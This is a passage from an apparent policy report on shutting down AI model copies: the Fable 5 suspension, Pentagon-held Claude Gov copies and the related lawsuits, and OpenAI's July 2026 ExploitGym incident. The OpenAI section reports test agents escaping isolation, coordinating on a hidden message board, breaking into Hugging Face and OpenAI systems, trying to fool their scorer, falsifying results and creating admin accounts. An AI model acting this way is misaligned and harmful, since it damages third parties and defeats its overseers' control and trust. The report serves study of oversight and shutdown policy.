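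Copies may have run earlier in the suspension too. During those weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Some of this work needs only saved conversations, but a thorough test would normally use the model itself. Anthropic did not say whether its American staff kept internal access, and its statements do not mention copies in classified government systems, where Anthropic cannot switch the model off.

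The weights survived the suspension. Vercel told customers that the restored Fable 5 was the same model as before, with only the safety classifiers changed (Zheng, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*). Amazon had launched it in two Bedrock regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, but on July 1 Classmethod found it listed in five, including Ireland and Tokyo but not Stockholm. Amazon may have added regions just before the suspension or just after it ended, and a listed region does not necessarily hold its own copy. But the order, as Anthropic described it, would not have prevented Amazon from putting stored copies in new data centres while customers were locked out.

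No government body or outside auditor seems to have published a check that the copies had stopped. The Commerce Department confirmed its order. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he listed Anthropic's commitments, which according to 9to5Mac included detecting and addressing security risks, reporting malicious activity and working with the government on future releases. The government researchers assessed how well the safeguards resisted misuse, which is a separate question from whether the shutdown worked.

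Anthropic had one way to check on Amazon. AWS explained at the launch that customers had to let Amazon share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic before they could use Fable 5 on Bedrock. Anthropic required this data to be kept for 30 days. If Bedrock had still been serving customers on June 13, their conversations should have appeared in Anthropic's records, which an auditor could also have used. The records would not have revealed a copy that Amazon was running for its own tests, or one that was loaded but idle.

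### What the suspension cost customers

Customers had almost no warning, and for most of the suspension nobody could tell them how long it would last. Vercel said it did not know if or when access would return. Steptoe warned law firms that a team that had standardised on one model could lose it overnight, for reasons unrelated to anything it had done.

The suspension probably did modest damage. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Forrester thought most large businesses had not yet built it into their products. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so anyone who had switched to Fable 5 that week could switch back. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article on the dispute, describes complaints from some customers that the model they got in July refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding work than before. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier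 flagged more harmless coding requests, which it passed to Opus 4.8.

The same order would have done far more harm a year later, when hospitals or banks might have depended on the model. A developer that expects a shutdown to ruin its customers will hesitate to carry one out. Forrester recommends that businesses keep an inventory of every process tied to a single model and test a replacement before they need it. Regulators have reason to want this too, because a developer can stop a model sooner when its customers have a replacement ready. If an order covered all of a developer's models, the replacement would have to come from another company.

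## Claude in classified Pentagon systems, where the developer has no off switch

Anthropic and its partners could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because they ran the copies that the public used. In the Pentagon's classified systems, the customer holds the copies, and Anthropic can neither stop them nor see what they are doing. This emerged in lawsuits over whether the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could treat Anthropic as a security risk. The lawsuits are the best public evidence about copies on a customer's isolated network. The shutdown test would require developers to be able to switch their models off, but the Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly because an official feared that it could do so.

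### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited, among other uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon worked under those terms until autumn 2025, when it demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

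On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Hegseth relied on two statutes that different courts review, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington.

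### How Claude reaches a classified network

The Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic trains for national-security customers and that refuse to work with classified material less often than commercial Claude does. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on August 27, gives the fullest public account of how these models reach the Pentagon. Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or to one of its main contractors. Cloud providers and the department then test it with prompts that resemble real tasks. Anthropic answers questions during the tests but does not run or supervise them. If the department approves the model, its staff use it through a partner company's platform.

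Anthropic has no access to the model once it is in use. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington on April 22, states that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff cannot log in to change or disable a running model. The department can admit Anthropic engineers with security clearances, but they would work under its instructions and supervision.

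Both the brief and the order describe a deployed model as "static", which means that its weights don't change with use and that Anthropic cannot send it an update. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department must test and approve before it replaces the old one. A static model can still respond badly to a prompt that nobody tried in testing. Deployed copies don't depend on Anthropic to keep running, so if the company found a dangerous flaw in a Claude Gov model, or went bankrupt, the copies would continue until somebody at the Pentagon or its contractors stopped them.

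Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes block it. Claude Gov has a much weaker monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything or alter the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot read the scores, though presumably the department or the platform's operator can. Anthropic cannot see the prompts either, so it is unlikely to know how many copies are running unless the customer tells it. It therefore cannot list or halt these copies on its own.

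Anthropic can therefore only rely on the customer's promise to follow its usage policy. If a Pentagon analyst broke the policy, Anthropic might never find out. If Anthropic did find out, it could complain, sue or refuse to supply the next model, but the current one would keep working. The government has described an Anthropic executive questioning Claude's use in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop that use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

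### The claim that Anthropic kept a back door

Hegseth's designation relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael dated it March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if the company felt the Pentagon had crossed its red lines. He wrote that the department would be operating a black box controlled by a hostile party, possibly with hidden back doors. In a declaration to the California court on March 17, he again said that Anthropic might shut Claude off.

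The government soon abandoned this claim. Two Anthropic executives submitted declarations about what the company could and could not do, and the government offered no evidence against them. Michael's next declaration, dated March 24, discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers later told Judge Lin that real-time access to deployed models was "not DoW's true concern". She concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". Anthropic had told the Washington court the same thing in April, and Axios' *Anthropic* reports that it also said the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

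"Undisputedly" is a legal finding about the evidence the two sides submitted, not the result of an independent engineering inspection. The technical evidence came from Anthropic, which had an interest in denying that it had a back door. But the Pentagon controls the systems, had strong reason to look for one, and was auditing its Anthropic software for malicious intrusions. Its lawyers never claimed the audit had found anything. Public evidence about a classified network is unlikely to get much better than this.

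The government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by hiding a flaw in it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument too, because the department tests each model and decides when to install it, and because many other software suppliers could attempt the same thing. The second reason is stronger, because testing could miss a behaviour that appears only in response to one rare prompt. However, the government gave the judge no evidence that its tests were inadequate.

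### Two courts and two definitions of supply-chain risk

The statute Judge Lin applied defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. She read this to mean covert acts, which would exclude a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude.

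On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled the other way, two to one, under the other statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever Anthropic's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant to cover an American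 company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

The two courts' views of the technology are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Anthropic can influence what a model refuses before delivering it, but can't detect or stop a forbidden use afterwards. One refusal the government cited in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using commercial Claude in 2025, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

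Both cases may still be open. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case there, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In the other case, the government appealed Judge Lin's March preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has appealed her August order.

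Neither court had to decide whether an off switch would be a supply-chain risk, because Anthropic doesn't have one in these systems. A switch that the developer disclosed and the customer accepted would hardly be sabotage on Judge Lin's reading, but on the D.C. Circuit's reading a switch could look worse than a trained refusal. The department may discover a refusal during testing, and a refusal affects only some tasks, whereas a developer with a switch could stop everything whenever it chose.

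Even if the Pentagon agreed to an off switch, that might not protect the developer, because the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions for more than a year before objecting to them. A developer that built an off switch to comply with a shutdown law could therefore lose its defence business unless Congress also changed the procurement statute.

### The case against a vendor's off switch

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues against vendor control in general terms. The institute, which filed a brief in Washington supporting the government, believes decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the President and the public. It argues that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or set conditions on access is an operational risk even if the vendor never intends sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, took a similar view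 in April, saying that operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

This argument has force even if the government treated Anthropic unfairly. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic denies that it ever wanted an approval role in military operations, and it offered contract language disclaiming any veto. But an officer who may have only minutes to respond to an attack can't wait for a company to grant an exception, and would be right to reject a system that required it.

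An off switch would also have changed the negotiations. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to accept his terms. If Anthropic had been able to stop the copies, it could have threatened to do so while the military was using them. Nothing suggests that it would have, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. But military planners still have to allow for the possibility that Anthropic's future management, or another company, would make that threat.

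A remote switch also needs a connection into a network that the Pentagon has isolated to keep outsiders away, and an enemy who captured that connection could disable the model during a war. A licence that expires unless the developer renews it would avoid a permanent connection, but the developer could then stop the model by refusing to renew.

The best reason to give the developer an off switch is that the developer may learn of a danger first. Anthropic has far more users outside the Pentagon than inside it, so it might discover through them that a model conceals its actions, and a related Claude Gov model might have the same fault. However, this is a stronger reason to require Anthropic to warn the Pentagon than to let Anthropic overrule it.

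The shutdown test is meant to prevent copies that nobody can stop. Letting a private company disable a government's systems because it disapproves of how they are used would need a separate justification. Some people may want the developer to have a switch so that it can restrain a government that uses AI to spy on its citizens. The fear of such spying is reasonable, and Anthropic's red lines partly reflect it.

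The administration ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5, but it wanted nobody outside government to be able to cut off the government's own copies. These positions are consistent, and other governments would probably want the same.

### How long the Pentagon expected removal to take

Trump gave agencies already using Anthropic's products, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase them out. Hegseth said that Anthropic would continue to provide its services for no more than six months. In early March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks, and set the same deadline for defence contractors. That period ended at the beginning of September. More than three weeks later, National Law Review wrote that the D.C. Circuit's ruling allowed the government to keep trying to make contractors stop using Claude,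 so some of that work was probably unfinished.

Civilian agencies moved much faster, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Trump posted his instruction at 3:47 pm on a Friday. That day, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration announced that it would immediately suspend Anthropic's models on a platform serving other agencies. By the end of the following week, Claude was no longer available inside the Treasury. Managers at the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks.

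These measures cut off users but did not necessarily stop any copies, since a firewall at one department does not affect a copy that a cloud company is running for several customers.

The six months are also a poor measure of how quickly the Pentagon could stop a copy in an emergency. An administrator with access to the right machines could probably end the programs within minutes, although no official seems to have published an estimate. Removal takes longer because people have come to rely on the model. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, told its employees to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives.

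Anthropic used the six-month timetable against the government in court, arguing that a department willing to tolerate the supposed danger for that long could have taken 30 days to hear the company's side. The timetable also shows a risk in relying on customers to stop their own copies, because a customer that needs six months to replace a model will be reluctant to halt it in an hour. The Pentagon wanted to get rid of Claude but feared losing it too soon. Before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to keep supplying the model. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out.

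### Exempting the copies, sharing control or transferring the duty

The hypothetical developer introduced at the start has 9,600 authorised copies, 100 of them on a customer's isolated network. The table shows how the developer would fare under four possible rules, assuming that its cloud partners obey it, that the customer can stop the copies on its network, and that leaked copies don't count.

| Rule for the 100 isolated copies | Copies that count | Copies that the responsible parties can halt | Result |
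|---|---|---|---|
| The developer must be able to halt them | 9,600 | 9,500 | Fails |
| They are exempt | 9,500 | 9,500 | Passes |
| Either the developer or the customer can halt them | 9,600 | 9,600 | Passes |
| The customer must be able to halt them | 9,600 | 9,600 | Passes |

The simplest answer is to exempt these copies from the test. SB 1047 would have allowed something close to this where a federal contract strictly conflicted with the bill. An exemption avoids making the developer promise a shutdown it cannot carry out. But the customer could expand from 100 copies to 10,000 and the developer would still get a perfect score, even if the new copies were helping to control weapons. If the exemption also covered private customers, developers could reduce their duties by selling more isolated copies.

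The effect of joint control depends on what each party can do alone. If either can stop the copies, the developer has the veto that the Pentagon rejected. If both must agree, an emergency stop could fail because nobody at the developer answers, so the arrangement would be worse than leaving the decision to the customer. For a rule about replication, it makes more sense to require both to agree before the customer starts more copies, because the customer could not then expand unnoticed. The Pentagon would still need a company's permission to expand a system during a war. It might accept a second government agency in the company's place, with cleared staff and no commercial interest.

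It seems best to transfer the duty to shut down copies from the developer to the customer. The customer has the machines and the staff to stop them, and EU law already requires high-risk systems to have a stop button for whoever operates them. The shutdown test would then be whether someone named in advance can list and halt each copy. For isolated copies, that person would work for the customer.

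The transfer should take effect before delivery, while the developer can still withhold the copy. The Pentagon already tests each new model before approving it, and it could add a drill in which its staff start several copies, order a shutdown and check that none is still running. Anthropic listed acceptance criteria and operational controls among the milder measures the Pentagon could have used instead of a ban, and the drill could be one of those criteria. The developer would have to warn the customer of any dangerous fault it found elsewhere, and the customer would have to name an official with authority to act on it. The customer would also have to keep a list of running copies and delete its stored copies when the contract ended.

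Checking that the customer does all this would be difficult, and Judge Lin's findings give reasons to doubt that the Pentagon could be trusted to check itself. Its regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk from Anthropic, but Michael did so instead, while negotiating the company's contract. The law also required Hegseth to explain to congressional committees which milder measures the department had considered, but he sent them six identical letters without that explanation. An official who depends on a model should not certify that his own staff can shut it down. An inspector general or another agency with cleared staff could observe the drills and report to Congress in secret.

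Transfer won't help if the customer can stop a dangerous copy but refuses. A developer that foresees this can refuse to deliver the model, much as Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions. But making delivery conditional on a shutdown duty could expose the developer to the treatment Anthropic received. Henderson warned in her dissent that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national-security threat. Congress should therefore impose the duty on the department by statute, so that developers don't have to demand it as a condition of sale.

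## OpenAI's test agents in July 2026: copies in custody but not accounted for

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's own servers broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Unlike Anthropic, which cannot reach the copies of Claude that the Pentagon holds, OpenAI could have stopped these agents at any time. It began to do so only eight days after the break-in started.

Most of the public evidence comes from two reports published on August 26, OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which tests AI models, wrote the second with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI chose the period they examined, June 26 to July 13, and could redact what they wrote. Their counts are estimates because they had to rely on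 GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read transcripts too long for people to get through. They warn that it made mistakes they may not have caught.

### The warnings and the attack

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some are probably impossible. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet, and it switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

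The isolation had already failed during earlier training. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 monitoring software raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised them that they did not need to stop it. Late on July 4 the agents' activity overwhelmed an internal service, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and let the hacking tests resume on July 7.

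OpenAI says the leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. That seems fair, since OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

By July 8 agents in the new tests were exchanging messages and using the internet again. Two days later they found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online. They extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's servers at 4:38 am UTC on July 11 and ran their own commands there that afternoon. They soon had administrator access to parts of the company's systems. They copied private data and source code.

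METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected it to check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have cheated successfully days earlier without attacking anybody.

About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

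Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and announced the break-in three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system but does not name OpenAI. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data.

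### More agents without more copies

METR counted 53 agents posting on the message board in the first three hours and 76 after six, and the total reached about 1,200 within five days. This growth required no new copy of the weights. OpenAI had started all the agents for its own tests, and agents that were already running, or that OpenAI launched later, found the board and joined.

Many agents can share one running copy, so the amount of hardware involved may have been modest. OpenAI has not published the number of agents per copy, but as a hypothetical example, all 1,200 agents would have needed 30 copies at 40 agents each, or 300 copies at four each. In either case, the company's ordinary systems for handling demand would have supplied the copies, so a law forbidding a model to copy its own weights would not have applied.

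The agents' work could also outlast them. The agent that started the main message board had little of its computing budget left, so it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent later directed hundreds of others. A project can be passed on this way in a text file, which is far easier to move than hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

OpenAI says that on July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the rebuilt service. If OpenAI had halted only the research model that led the attack, the second model could still have picked up those keys.

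All these agents nevertheless depended on OpenAI's servers. A large share of them stopped simultaneously at about 1:30 am UTC on July 12, and the attack dwindled. Those that stopped included all 11 agents that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR could not find out why they stopped, but thinks some outside process probably killed them. If so, OpenAI's systems may have ended the worst of the attack a week before anyone at the company knew about it. The remaining agents kept working, and some later turned to OpenAI's internal network.

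### What was halted and when

On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert at 12:03 pm UTC, and staff began stopping the active ExploitGym runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later, at 5:37 pm. Anthropic took about an hour less to cut off Fable 5 after receiving the government's order. During those hours between the alert and the shutdown, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of the company's storage services and created a new administrator account.

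On July 20, OpenAI blocked all new launches of the test. Its responders also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same credentials, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch bill.

| Date | Who acted | What stopped | What remained |
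|---|---|---|---|
| July 12 | Unknown | Many agents, including the main coordinators | Other agents in the tests |
| July 13 | Hugging Face | The agents' access to its systems | The agents themselves |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI | ExploitGym runs, then all new launches | Other uses of the research model |
| By July 23 | OpenAI | All reported work by the model's family | At least one version nobody had noticed |
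| July 25 | OpenAI | All training and running of the model and its derivatives | The unnoticed version |
| July 29 | OpenAI | The unnoticed version | Stored weights, under restricted access |

The last three rows matter most for the shutdown test. By July 23, OpenAI had received reports that all work involving this family of research models had stopped. Six days later, it found another checkpoint (a version of the model's weights saved during training) still receiving a little traffic on its own servers. This happened during an emergency that involved its executives, outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI could halt each copy it knew about, but its list of copies was incomplete.

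OpenAI also had no quick way to find everything it wanted to stop. In late August, it was still developing a tool that would let responders find and halt tests across the company by type of work, type of agent or task.

OpenAI stopped the tests that used GPT-5.6 Sol but kept selling the model throughout. The copies serving customers had safeguards that the test agents lacked, and withdrawing them would have deprived customers of the model because of something that happened elsewhere. An order to halt "the models involved" would have applied to the customer copies as well as the test agents.

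### Whether any weights left OpenAI

No public evidence shows that anyone, human or agent, copied OpenAI's weights during the incident. OpenAI's report lists stolen data, source code and credentials in detail, so it would probably have included a known theft of weights. However, it does not state that no weights were stolen. The agents had administrator access to a research cluster by July 19, and METR did not examine that part of the incident.

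OpenAI then moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. A careful company would take these steps whether or not it suspected a theft.

The agents ran code on Hugging Face's machines, but the code OpenAI describes consisted of small programs that carried out instructions and sent back results. The models giving the instructions apparently stayed at OpenAI. In this report's terms, no copy is known to have escaped, although many news accounts describe a model that escaped. Hugging Face still had to replace its credentials and repair its systems.

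### The ability to halt and the decision to halt

About 205 hours passed between the first theft of Hugging Face's secrets and the first deliberate stop. OpenAI took 199 of those hours, or 97%, to raise the alert that led to the halt. An instant shutdown switch would have shortened the delay by less than six hours.

Counting from July 11 is also generous to the company, because by then staff had already decided once to let the agents continue. The June 27 alert came 22 days before the halt. The on-call team could stop the run and knew which test had caused the alert. It probably didn't know that a different team had seen agents reaching the internet a month earlier, or that the message board let agents build on each other's work. An alert about a hacking test is also easy to dismiss, because the test is supposed to produce hacking.

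The best argument for stopping on June 27 anyway is that it would have done little harm, since nobody outside OpenAI depended on the run. A developer needs strong evidence of danger to withdraw a product from hospitals, but pausing an internal test for a day wastes some computing time and annoys some researchers. Developers should therefore halt tests on much weaker evidence.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, so it could take about an hour to go from detection to pause. It is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

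The alarm was genuine, so under that rule the June 27 run should have stopped, but only if OpenAI's system had rated the alarm as severe. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI has used what it learned from this incident to better detect the same kinds of behaviour, so the claim is weak evidence of how the monitoring would perform in an unfamiliar incident.

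### Two other delays in 2026

OpenAI learned only in August that one of its agents had entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18, at least 44 days earlier. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible nine days after the break-in began. Hugging Face had detected the attack, investigated it and published its findings, which OpenAI could match with its own evidence. If a victim notices less or doesn't report what it finds, the developer has to rely on its own records.

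Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, beginning in April. The disclosure came at least three months after the first break-in. This delay is not directly comparable with OpenAI's nine days, because a company may know about an incident for some time before announcing it. But it shows that outsiders can wait a long time to learn which developer's agents were on their systems.

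Anthropic's case also supports TJ Marlin's objection to the kill switch bill, that stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, according to the news agency Anadolu. Because the package is ordinary software, it can keep running without a model, so somebody has to find the owners of those systems and get them to delete it.

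OpenAI faced a smaller version of the same job. In the first hours of July 20, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down six sets of programs that agents had started. OpenAI also had to remove files from an outside service and rebuild a compromised cluster. The shutdown test checks whether a developer can halt the copies, but after an attack the developer would also need to know what the agents had left behind.

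### What a partial halt involves

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its work for much longer than the emergency lasted. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. This form of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28 while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. On August 26 it wrote that some research was slowly resuming under new controls and that the effort had caused significant cost and delay.

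On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then announced another pause, covering all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

Pausing tool use leaves copies running. A model without tools can still answer questions, but it cannot open a website or run a program, so the July agents could not have done most of what they did. A tool pause is therefore an attractive middle course between doing nothing and a full shutdown. However, it does not satisfy the shutdown test, which requires computation to stop, and it requires more knowledge. To shut everything down, a company needs to know which machines run the model. To pause tool use, it must also know which of those jobs have tools and what counts as a tool,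 so a developer with poor records might find a full shutdown easier.

In both cases OpenAI decided what to pause and when to resume, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked that the paused work had stopped. The checkpoint OpenAI found on July 29 is a good reason for such a check.

### What an inventory of agents should record

OpenAI needed a record of each test, or each batch of agents, detailed enough to show when the agents' behaviour no longer matched their task. A list of running copies would not have shown that the agents were attacking someone, because every copy could have been on the list, on the right machine and with permission to exist. The table gives an invented entry for one ExploitGym run, along with the fact from 2026 that makes each field worth keeping.

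| Field | Invented entry | Why it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named manager, and a deputy on call who may stop the run | The leaders handling the July 5 outage did not know what another team had seen in May |
| Purpose | Break into the assigned test software and nothing else | Staff traced the June 27 alert to a hacking test and let it continue |
| Start time | July 7, 9 pm UTC, with the time and reason for its end added later | METR could not explain why so many agents stopped on July 12 |
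| Permissions | One login, for this run only | Many research jobs had shared a single login |
| Network reach | The assigned target and approved software downloads | Any contact with Hugging Face would have broken the limit |
| Expiry | July 9, unless the owner renews it | A little-used checkpoint kept running until July 29 |

Purpose and network reach are the most useful for catching an attack in progress, because software can compare them with what agents actually do. If a run is allowed to contact only its assigned target, it should cause an alarm the first time it reaches anything else. Expiry helps with work that attracts no attention, because a forgotten copy stops on its own instead of running until someone finds it.

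*When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary on the incident by the security group SANS Internet Storm Center, supports two of these fields. It recommends giving every program the fewest permissions it needs, using credentials that expire quickly, and watching for machine accounts that behave like a very fast human. These are old rules of computer security that would have helped OpenAI even if its agents had been ordinary software.

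The entry should also name the exact model version and the running copies in use. Responders could then stop the test copies of GPT-5.6 Sol without stopping the customers' copies, and they could see immediately that the agents of July 19 were using a different model. The entry could also list the accounts, files and programs that the agents create, so that someone can remove them afterwards.

The agents must not be able to edit the inventory. About 7% of the transcripts that METR reviewed contained results that agents had falsified, though all the examples it found involved small experiments. By July 19 agents also had enough access that METR could not rule out changes to the saved messages. It could not have ruled out changes to an inventory kept on the same cluster either.

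### Identifiers that outsiders can read

An internal inventory helps the developer, but Hugging Face needed to know whose agents it was dealing with. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues for shared technical systems that would, among other things, attribute an agent's actions to the agent, its user or another responsible party. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the standards websites already use for logins, so that a service could check who had authorised an agent and what it was allowed to do. Together, these proposals cover the owner and permissions in the table. They would also help establish which AI caused the damage, a problem that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib raise in liability law.

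An agent using stolen credentials will not volunteer its identifier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's logins, so a system that relied on them to identify themselves would have failed. The developer would have to attach the identifier to everything its test agents send out, at the edge of its own network. Even that would miss traffic that left by a route the developer did not know about, as happened in July.

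Identifiers would still be useful for the much larger number of agents that go wrong without trying to hide. Each identifier would need to come with a contact who can stop the agent and who answers at night. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, but the two companies did not connect their investigations until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

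## Open-weight releases and leaked weights

In July 2026 OpenAI could halt each copy it found because all of them ran on its own servers. A developer cannot halt the copies other people start once its weights are on their computers, whether it published the weights or somebody leaked them. A shutdown test that counts such copies would forbid open release, but excluding them would exempt the copies that are hardest to stop. Much of the fight over SB 1047 was about whether to count them.

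### What happens to the files after a download

An open-weight model usually begins as a set of files on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Some people who download the files upload them elsewhere, creating mirrors. Others convert the files, often by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware with some loss of quality. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Still others fine-tune the model and publish the result under a new name.

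These changes make copies harder to recognise as well as to count. A hosting site can spot an exact duplicate by its checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, but converting or fine-tuning the model changes the checksum completely.

Download figures are a poor guide to the number of running copies. In 2024, AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* reported over 1 million downloads of Meta's Llama 3 and over 600 derivatives uploaded to Hugging Face. But someone can download the files once and start a thousand copies, or download them ten times and never run them. The count of derivatives also leaves out private versions. The same statement mentions thousands of organisations that customise Llama 3 and other open models with the help of Databricks, a data company, and most of them probably had no reason to publish their versions.

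By 2026 the large open-weight models included the GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek families, all from Chinese developers. The best open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones. Their size did little to slow their spread. GLM 5.1, at 756 gigabytes, would take about an hour and 40 minutes to download at one gigabit a second. Anthropic needed 4 hours and 38 minutes to cut off Fable 5. If a developer regretted an open-weight release and withdrew it equally fast, others would already have had time to download complete copies.

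Such a developer could still stop its own service. As in an EU recall, it could also ask hosting sites to remove the files and, if its licence allowed, end the right to use the model. It could then sue anyone it could identify who kept using the model. A court might order that person to stop, but the developer's engineers could not shut down the copy themselves, because they cannot log in to the machine. A downloaded model can start without contacting its developer. Adding a check that required contact would achieve little, because the weights are only numbers, and users could load them with software that omits the check.

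### Meta's LLaMA, March 2023

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered its first four LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, only to researchers who requested access and agreed to a noncommercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the leak. Meta said it would approve applicants case by case, CyberScoop reported.

A week later somebody posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a system that splits files into pieces that downloaders pass on to one another. No central server needs to hold the files, so no single company can remove them at a developer's request. Users soon put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face as well. Someone also asked for the torrent link to be added to Meta's own GitHub page.

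Meta responded with takedown requests. Vice quotes a notice in which the company called one upload "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". The uploader's GitHub repository went offline, and Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, warned people not to upload the weights. But CyberScoop found the model easily available through various torrents.

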